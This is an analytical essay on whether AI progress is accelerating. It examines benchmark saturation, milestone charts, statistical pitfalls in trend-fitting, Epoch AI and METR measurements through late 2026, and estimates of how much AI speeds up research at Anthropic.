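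Unfinished cases are a large share of the real data. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old and found that nearly half showed saturation, more often among the older ones. A mean life computed from only the saturated benchmarks would have the same bias as in the table.

The end of a benchmark's life is also hard to date. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's expected random error to get a ratio $R$, and define a saturation index as $e^{-R^2}$. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the error as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions. For a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%, the index is 0.64, which they would class as moderate. It would be practically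 zero if the formula used the full number of questions, and above 0.99 if it ignored the number altogether. When Akhtar and colleagues tried these alternatives on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks kept the same class, out of five. A claim that benchmarks' lives are shrinking therefore needs one definition of saturation for all years.

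### Lists of milestones

Claims about technology in general usually rely on lists of great events, since no benchmark covers both the wheel and the World Wide Web. The best-known example is a chart in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. Kurzweil concludes that biological evolution and technology have both accelerated continually.

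The main objection is that people remember and list recent events in finer detail. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (Schmidhuber, 2006) suggests that memories and history books give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, so the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much room as the period from four to eight. Even if important events had happened at a steady rate, a list made this way might have entries 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years ago. The gaps between entries would be 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, and they would form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

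Lists of milestones used to measure progress seem to divide recent history more finely than the distant past. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, lists 28 milestones in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). One entry covers the formation of the solar system, the formation of the Earth and the origin of life, while Kurzweil's chart has separate entries for the personal computer and the Web.

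Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525. Printing had come to Europe around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. The historian would have continued the halving with gaps of 12, 6 and 3 years and predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber's own list has intervals that keep halving towards 2040, but he warns readers to distrust it because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see that date.

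Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by plotting fifteen lists of events together, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He found the same trend, with more scatter. This is a good response to the suspicion that he picked events to fit the trend, but a much weaker one to the objection about memory. As Schmidhuber notes, Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries and could share the same bias. Two of the fifteen lists are by Modis, so the lists aren't all independent.

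Modis once raised the possibility that there is no acceleration, after someone told him he should have listed Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he answers that the few most important milestones should survive the passage of time. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward, a period too short for people to have forgotten much. That is plausible for the printing press, but it does little to support the longer trend going back to the origin of life. One of the lists he added for the new analysis also came from ChatGPT, which learned from much the same modern writing.

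Modis's own reading of the data is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's. He assumes that all major milestones are equally important and that the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He fits a bell-shaped curve that peaks about now. The curve puts the next milestone comparable with AI around 2050 to 2052 and the one after it between 2085 and 2092, and the intervals keep growing. The fit is close, but it has three adjustable numbers and only thirteen data points, and Modis notes that the points before the Renaissance follow a pure exponential. The evidence for a coming slowdown is therefore thin. He and Kurzweil also drew opposite forecasts from overlapping lists of milestones, which is a reason to put little weight on either forecast.

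#### Extending the line

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before his book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took this further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), arguing that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

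Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension invalid. He wrote that a straight line can be continued only if the time axis is linear and the technologies behind the trend won't run into a limit, and that the charts with two logarithmic axes show only that acceleration happened in the past. He is right about the mathematics. On those axes, the gap between events is roughly proportional to their age, so it must shrink to nothing at whatever date the author counts back from. The charts are therefore no evidence that a singularity is near. They can support only a claim about the past, where the objection about memory is strongest.

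Kelly's thought experiment could be turned into a test. If events were speeding up towards a fixed date such as 2045, a complete record from 1800 would give a line that levelled off at its recent end, because 1800 was still far from that date. If memory produces the pattern, the lists people made in 1800 should give a line about as straight as Kurzweil's. Lists from different centuries would be much better evidence than another fifteen lists from the present century. A quantity that people recorded at the time, such as the price of a given amount of light or computing, would be better still.

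### Jumps, slopes and breakpoints

Measurements made at the time can also mislead, particularly near the end of a series. Suppose an index rises ten points a year, but a new training method adds an extra ten points in one year, so the yearly values are 100, 110, 120, 140, 150 and 160. An analyst who fits a line to the third, fourth and fifth values gets a slope of 15 points a year, concludes that progress is 50% faster, and adds 15 to the fifth value to predict 165 for the sixth. The actual value is 160, because the new method raised the index once and the underlying rise stayed at ten points a year.

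A feedback loop that gains strength should keep making the slope steeper, while a jump may come from one good idea that nobody can repeat. To separate the two, an analyst can fit a curve that allows both a jump and a new slope, as Epoch AI did for the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Estimating both reliably takes several data points on each side of the change.

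One impressive new model is not enough to show that progress is speeding up. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, but Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

Measurements can also mislead when an analyst picks the date where a chart seems to bend and then tests whether the bend is significant. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty if the date was fixed in advance. With ten dates to choose from and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 40%, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Trying several benchmarks and reporting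 the one whose trend bends raises it again.

A common safeguard is to penalize more complicated curves. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Epoch AI used to decide whether one of its curves should have a break, adds a penalty of $\ln n$ for each fitted number, where $n$ is the number of data points. With 20 points, a break that adds a date and a second slope has to reduce the squared errors by about 26% to justify including it. It is better to take the date from outside the data, such as the release date of a new kind of model, and best to test the break on results that came in after the analyst chose it.

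### Tests that follow the models

Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard but not hopeless for current models, and this by itself can make progress look faster. Suppose a model line gains a steady ten ECI points a year, and a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1 appears when the best model scores 10% on it. Under the ECI's formula, scores over the next five years would be about 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%. The yearly gains would be 13, 22, 24, 17 and 8 percentage points, so steady progress would look like acceleration at first and then like a slowdown. A commentator who switched to a newer benchmark every three years would see only the period of rising gains each time.

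Reporting results on a fixed set of tests, including those that have become boring, prevents this. But choosing the set is difficult even for careful researchers. Akhtar and colleagues took many of their benchmarks from developers' reports and kept those that appeared in at least five. This is a reasonable way to find tests that people use, but a benchmark from last year qualifies only if developers adopted it quickly, while one from 2019 had years to catch on. The old and new benchmarks in such a sample may therefore differ in ways other than age, such as how quickly developers adopted them.

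Developers also train their models for the skills that others measure. A company that could improve ten skills by one point each might instead improve only the two that appear in benchmarks, by five points each. Measured progress would then be five times faster, although the average gain across all ten skills would be the same. The gains in the two skills may be real, but it would be a mistake to assume that the other skills improved as much. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own evidence of acceleration, which comes mostly from programming and mathematics.

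Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop a company from training for that type of problem. Akhtar and colleagues expected benchmarks with public questions to saturate faster than private ones but found little difference. This is weak evidence, because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. A better check is a test from a field that developers had no particular reason to target, written after they finished training the model.

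The time horizon may also mislead because the tasks used to measure it are tidier than much real work. METR rated its longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16, giving points for features, such as unclear goals, that make real work harder than an exercise. Second Thoughts notes that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends among its tidier and messier tasks, but progress could be slower on work messier than any of them. Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as production grows, but faster for transistors than for wind turbines.

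### Release dates and research effort

Most charts of AI progress plot each model at its public release date, which can be months after the company began using it. A constant delay shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope, but a changing delay distorts it. If a company finishes a model every six months and releases the first after six months, the second after four, the third after two and the fourth immediately, the releases come four months apart. If each model doubles some ability, the public sees a doubling time of four months instead of six. If the company becomes more cautious and its delays grow, the public sees a slowdown, even if work inside the company has sped up. It would be better to plot the date each model finished training, but outsiders seldom know it.

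Finally, progress can speed up simply because more people are working on it. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff from 100 to 200 and the number of useful improvements it finds in a year goes from 20 to 30. Progress has sped up by half, but each researcher now finds 0.15 improvements a year instead of 0.2, so the growth came entirely from hiring. If a feedback loop were at work, the same number of people and chips would produce more. When AI does some of the research, the inputs need to include the chips that run it, or its work will look like a gain in human productivity. The output also has to be something that AI doesn't inflate directly, as it can inflate counts of papers or lines of code.

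### What a claim of acceleration should state

A claim that AI is accelerating is worth testing once it states:

1. The quantity, for example the 50% time horizon on a fixed set of software tasks.
2. The scale on which its growth has sped up, such as a shorter doubling time.
3. The period, including the date of any break and whether the analyst chose that date before seeing the data.
4. The population of systems, with a rule for including unreleased models and, in studies of lifetimes, the cases that haven't finished.
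5. The growth in staff, computing and spending over the same period.
6. The rival curve that the accelerating one beats, at least a steady trend and a steady trend with one jump, preferably on data that arrived after the fit.

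## What benchmark trends show

Epoch AI's April 2026 study meets most of those conditions and found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Two of the measures were the ECI, which Epoch extended back to March 2022, and the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch built the other two by fitting the same kind of S-shaped curve to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. One combines mathematics tests ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath. The other covers the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2, for which Epoch first corrected the scores for lucky guesses and for ceilings below 100%. For example, if guessing gives 20% and the ceiling is 90%, a raw score of 55% is halfway between them and counts as 50%.

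The table lists the eight curves that Epoch fitted to each measure, starting with the slowest growth.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | One jump and one change of rate |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
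| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | A rate that rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | A rate that keeps rising, at a pace that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | A rate that rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | An infinite rate at the date $t_0$ |

The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means its doubling time is constant, and an exponential curve means its doubling time keeps shrinking.

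Epoch compared the curves by how well each predicted later scores from earlier ones. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted scores for the next six months and recorded the error. It then added the next model to the fit and repeated this to the end of the data. A curve that fits noise in the early data does badly on this test. Epoch also tried shorter and longer forecasts, but it had chosen six months as the main test in advance, so it could not pick the period that gave the most striking result.

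Epoch repeated the analysis on four versions of the data: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises gradually between records. The main conclusions held for all four. Epoch also tested how stable the curve rankings were by removing single data points, or blocks of a tenth of the data, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. It describes this check as approximate.

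For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. The two lines imply that progress changed pace once, while an exponential implies that it is still speeding up. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, because nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have known that reasoning models would need a separate line.

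On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in slope.

### A steeper line that has stayed straight

In an earlier analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives the rates as 8.1 points a year before that date and 15.3 after it. If the time horizon doubles with roughly every five points, its doubling time would have fallen from 7.4 months to 3.9.

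In a new analysis using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. On the day of that release, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

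The reasoning line has been very straight. The table compares some record-setting models with it. Epoch fitted the line before GPT-6 Astra came out, so that model's score tests the forecast. The score comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Released | ECI | Epoch's line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
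| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, slightly behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first. They also give Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166, although Lee had it at 164 a few weeks earlier. Two points represent about seven weeks of progress at the current rate, so small differences between editions of the index mean little.

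The line has not bent upwards, as it should have by now if a feedback loop were gaining strength quickly. This is decent evidence against self-sustaining acceleration in general benchmark scores up to October 2026. A weak loop could still be part of why the line is steep, and a new change of pace would be slow to show in the index. For mid-November, Epoch's line is at 168, with a 90% interval from about 164.5 to 174. If the rate had doubled in June, the best score would only just have reached the top of that interval five months later.

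The change of pace in 2024 probably came too early for AI research assistants to have caused it, since evidence that they sped up engineers was still lacking in early 2025.

Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation either, because April 2024 is five months before o1-mini. In Epoch's data, the best score among non-reasoning models also rose faster over time, by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 was far ahead of other models when it came out, so a trend line that starts with it rises slowly, which makes the contrast with reasoning models look larger. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction, so these yearly gains are rough. Still, it seems safer to say that progress sped up during 2024 than to credit one kind of model. Epoch notes that, within a few months,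 developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing while answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning.

### Work that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning helps explain why the measured gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a good mark. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or test a piece of code, and it can do so millions of times at little cost. Judging a legal strategy or a study design takes an expert, who is slow and expensive, and a model trained on experts' marks may learn to sound convincing instead of being right.

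WeirdML complicates this explanation, because a program marks its problems too. Epoch suggests the difference is that WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. If so, automatic marking makes fast gains possible, but developers also have to train for something close to the test.

Gains differ even between the two favoured fields. Jaeho Lee reports a version of the ECI for each. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 would not show the six-point gap between its two field scores, which is worth about five months of progress.

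Results outside these fields are mixed. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had given six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate that work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and again none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. These results are good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee competence at office work. They aren't evidence of slow progress, which would require scores for older models on the same tasks.

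Models have improved very quickly on some games and simulations. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models had trouble winning Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but six months later they won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. A computer can tell whether the model won the game or moved the object, even though neither test is mathematics or programming in the usual sense. Fast gains may therefore depend mainly on whether the work is easy to check.

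### The time horizon outgrew its tasks

METR's time horizon gives a similar picture of a change around 2024, though the size of the change depends on the period. METR's table of January 2026 has these doubling times:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days, or about 6.4 months |
| From 2023 | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 89 days |

Epoch AI had found a much smaller change, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. Its data predated METR's January revision, which changed the tasks and the estimates for 14 models. METR later corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a quarter. The correction matters when comparing individual models but hardly affects the trend. For example, if it lowered the latest horizon by 20% and left one from two years earlier unchanged, an 89-day doubling time would become 93 days.

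A more serious problem, found by Nguyen and Fithian, is that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. The best models crossed most of this range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the tasks, but not all of it, because growth stayed fast afterwards. By METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days.

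The measure has largely stopped working for the strongest models. METR (2026) called its enlarged task set nearly saturated in its February progress report, only a month after introducing the set. The estimates were already very uncertain before that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The ends of that interval are almost two doublings apart, or about six months of progress at the recent pace.

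When a model passes most of METR's tasks, METR has to extend its curve of success rate against task length beyond those tasks. By the estimates available in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take people about 14 hours with 50% reliability and one-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Suppose a stronger model has a curve of the same steepness and succeeds at 80% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be 14 times 16 hours, or 224 hours. If it succeeded at only 70% of those tasks, its horizon would be about 80 hours. With 30 tasks of that length, the difference between 80% and 70% is three tasks, so a few badly written ones could change the ranking of the best models.

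In June 2026 METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. METR also skips some models because its capacity is limited, which leaves gaps in the record where a new acceleration would show up. The much longer tasks in its November update should help, but a longer horizon on those tasks is evidence of faster progress only if METR also tests older models on them.

### How long hard tests last

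New tests have become unusable very quickly, as the table shows. Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains its hardest problems, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, and the FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, in July.

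| Test | At launch | Latest result | Time to near-saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months, with a changed set of problems |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Still open after 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features | No comparable score | 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 months, with a changed set-up |
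| METR's enlarged task set | January 2026 | Nearly saturated, February 2026 | 1 month |
| EBR-bench | July 2026 | Models struggled to learn from experience | Open at launch |
| Epoch's own office work | October 2026 | No model met the standard, November 2026 | Still open |

Epoch replaced the original 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The 5% and 97.6% scores are therefore from different tests, though the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

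Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with a harness that treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. OpenAI describes the test as saturated. The higher score is useful for judging what the product can do, but the lower one is better for comparing models over time.

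Scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 30% in July and 62.7% in September. On the log-odds scale, the natural scale for an S-shaped curve, they gained about one unit a month in both periods. Progress was therefore extremely fast but not obviously speeding up, as far as three points can show.

The table can't show that tests in general are wearing out faster, since it has no older tests to compare at the same age.

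### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

The claim of a second acceleration began with Anthropic. It released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and two months later announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence that spring. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two. On Epoch's version, outside analysts estimated a score of about 161. Todd considered that on trend and thought the estimate was probably a little too high. Epoch's later trend line supports him, with a value of 159.6 for early April and an interval from 156.7 to 164.2.

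Todd suspects that the two indices differ because Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the estimate of 161 is a conversion of Anthropic's data. The comparison group matters too. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was about two points below the trend line for the whole industry, so the jump from 155 to 161 was a big acceleration for Anthropic's models but raised the industry's best score only slightly above trend.

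The size of the acceleration Anthropic estimated also depends heavily on where the new trend starts. It estimated that progress sped up 1.9-fold if the change came with Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it came with Opus 4.6. The later start leaves so little data after the break that the new slope mostly describes one model.

Todd considers four explanations:

1. Mythos Preview could be a fluke, or Anthropic could simply have caught up.
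2. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every two months.
3. The model could have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that make long tasks little harder than medium ones.
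4. AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

He finds the first two most plausible. The fourth would require AI to have helped researchers much more than he thinks it did. Based on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he thinks AI made them about 1.6 times as productive. He expects this to make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power.

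If the third explanation were right, time horizons would grow faster and faster even without a feedback loop in research. A commenter on Todd's essay objects that a junior programmer who can finish a task of several weeks alone can't necessarily plan a project of several years. Long projects may require different skills, not just more of the same ones. Measured time horizons couldn't settle the matter, because METR's longest task took only 30 hours. Todd estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview from its score on Anthropic's index, but METR reported only that it was at least 16 hours.

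Later releases mostly support Todd's caution. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the company's earlier trend, while Mythos Preview was almost six points above it. This is weak evidence, since the two models must have been in development at the same time. Todd had proposed a better test, checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch's line and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above, both well within the normal scatter.

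That is weaker evidence about Anthropic than about the industry. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company's benchmark progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Globaia explains that this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the index and includes unreleased models. The public ECI can't be used to refute a claim about unreleased models. New public models have also continued to appear. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 percentage points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Without a trend for that test, the gain doesn't show whether progress has sped up.

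### The case for a temporary acceleration

The change of pace in 2024 may not last if it came from scaling up reinforcement learning. Developers started with very little of it, so they could increase it much faster than their total spending. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget that quadruples every year, a company can increase the computing for it sixteenfold a year for three years, as its share rises to 4%, 16% and then 64%. The share can't quadruple again, so reinforcement learning can soon grow only about as fast as the budget. Progress would then return to roughly its earlier rate, from a higher level.

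This argument fits the evidence that progress sped up before AI helped researchers much, and it explains why the fastest gains were on tasks that programs can grade. A rival explanation, the feedback loop, predicts nearly the opposite, because a loop should get stronger as models improve.

There is some sign that gains in reliability are slowing. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above trend on METR's 50% horizon but on trend or slightly below it at 80%. A model that can sometimes do very long tasks but is unreliable on much shorter ones may look more advanced on the usual 50% chart than it is in practice. But the difference was well within the uncertainty, and one model is weak evidence of a new trend.

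People who made the argument early in 2026 expected progress to slow that year or in 2027. The 2026 date looks wrong on the ECI. If the best score had risen by only 8 points a year from the start of 2026, it would have been about 161 in early September, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166. A slowdown in 2027 remains possible, and it will take time to test for one with the index. Epoch's interval is so wide that the best score would still be inside it on 1 January 2027 even if that score had stopped rising at the beginning of October.

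## AI systems that speed up AI research

The most detailed evidence on whether a feedback loop is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's employees report far bigger gains in their own work.

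### One turn of the loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if its training problems were ordered from easy to hard. She picks this idea over dozens of others and writes code to sort the problems. She trains two small models, one on sorted problems and one on unsorted ones, and compares their scores. If sorting seems to help, her team decides whether to use it in the company's next big training run. The feedback loop is complete when the new model starts helping with research.

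The table gives each step an invented length, first without AI and then with AI that makes coding twelve times as fast.

| Step | AI's role in late 2026 | What sets the pace | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | Assists | Human judgement | 1 | 1 |
| Write the code | Does most of it | Human review of important code | 5 | 0.4 |
| Run the experiment | Helps to set it up | Chips and waiting time | 2 | 2 |
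| Read the result | Assists | Human judgement | 1 | 1 |
| Decide what enters the next model | Assists | People and the date of the next big run | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 | 5.4 |

Coding has changed more than any other step in AI research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, writes that people now produce very little code by hand. He also describes colleagues who had AI redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. But when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said the speed-up was mainly in engineering and much less in research judgement. In the autumn, its staff still told METR that AI mostly assists them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

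The researcher in the table could truthfully say that she codes twelve times as fast, but she tests ideas only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, each idea would take five days, so the gain could never exceed a factor of two. Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

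With $p$ at 0.5 and $s$ at 12, this gives 1.85.

If she starts another idea while the experiment runs, she could test 2.3 times as many ideas, because her own work on each one falls from 8 days to 3.4. But the company would then need 2.3 times as many chips for her experiments. Brinsa (2026) also points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping.

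### What employees report and what trials measure

In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, that was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

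People can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower on average. Kwa attributes part of this error to their inexperience with AI.

The slowdown finding is out of date. By November 2025, METR had recruited about 40 developers for a follow-up and recorded around 300 tasks (METR, 2025). The new data in METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers the period to February, suggest that more recent models do speed developers up. But by then METR no longer trusted the method, for two reasons.

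Some developers refused to take part in the trial, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it by hand. The trial therefore missed some of the work AI helps with most, so the real gain was probably larger than the measured one.

The other was that developers had begun running several AI agents at once. Suppose a developer needs two hours for each of three tasks without AI. With AI, she works on all three together and finishes them after three hours. In a trial that times each task, AI would appear to slow her down, because each task took three hours instead of two, even though she did six hours of work in three.

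These problems have left researchers relying more on surveys, which also have faults. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey supported an argument that AI was far from automating research, so errors in self-reports don't always exaggerate AI's effect.

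Even an accurate report of time saved can overstate the value of the work. Suppose AI takes one hour to build a chart that would have taken a researcher twelve. She may feel she has saved eleven hours, but she would never have spent twelve hours on that chart, and it may be worth only an hour or two of her time. Such work is common. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that in an August 2025 study of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

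Some of the extra work is useful research. According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic told METR that some experiments never got done before AI because coding a single idea could take two days. Now the staff try many more ideas. The added experiments are probably less promising on average than the ones people always found time for, but a few may prove important.

### How much eight times as much code is worth

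Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from this figure, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything to match the help they get from AI.

He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with code. In the simplest model, each 1% increase in code then raises research output by 0.5%. Eight times as much code therefore multiplies research output by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

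The weak point seems to be how well code can replace other work. If every idea needs a fixed amount of thinking, as in the Amdahl example, more code is of little use. If researchers can replace careful thinking with many quick experiments, it is very useful. Kwa therefore adds an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is low if code and other work have to go together and high if one can replace the other. With $g$ as the speed-up in coding, $M$ as the increase in code and $\beta$ as the original share of time spent coding, the uplift $U$ satisfies

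$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

At $\sigma = 1$, where the first formula breaks down, the simple model takes over. Setting $M$ to 8 and $\beta$ to 0.5 gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
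| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row because the changes in the other two columns offset each other. In the top row, researchers use most of the time they save for other work, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. In the bottom row, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough.

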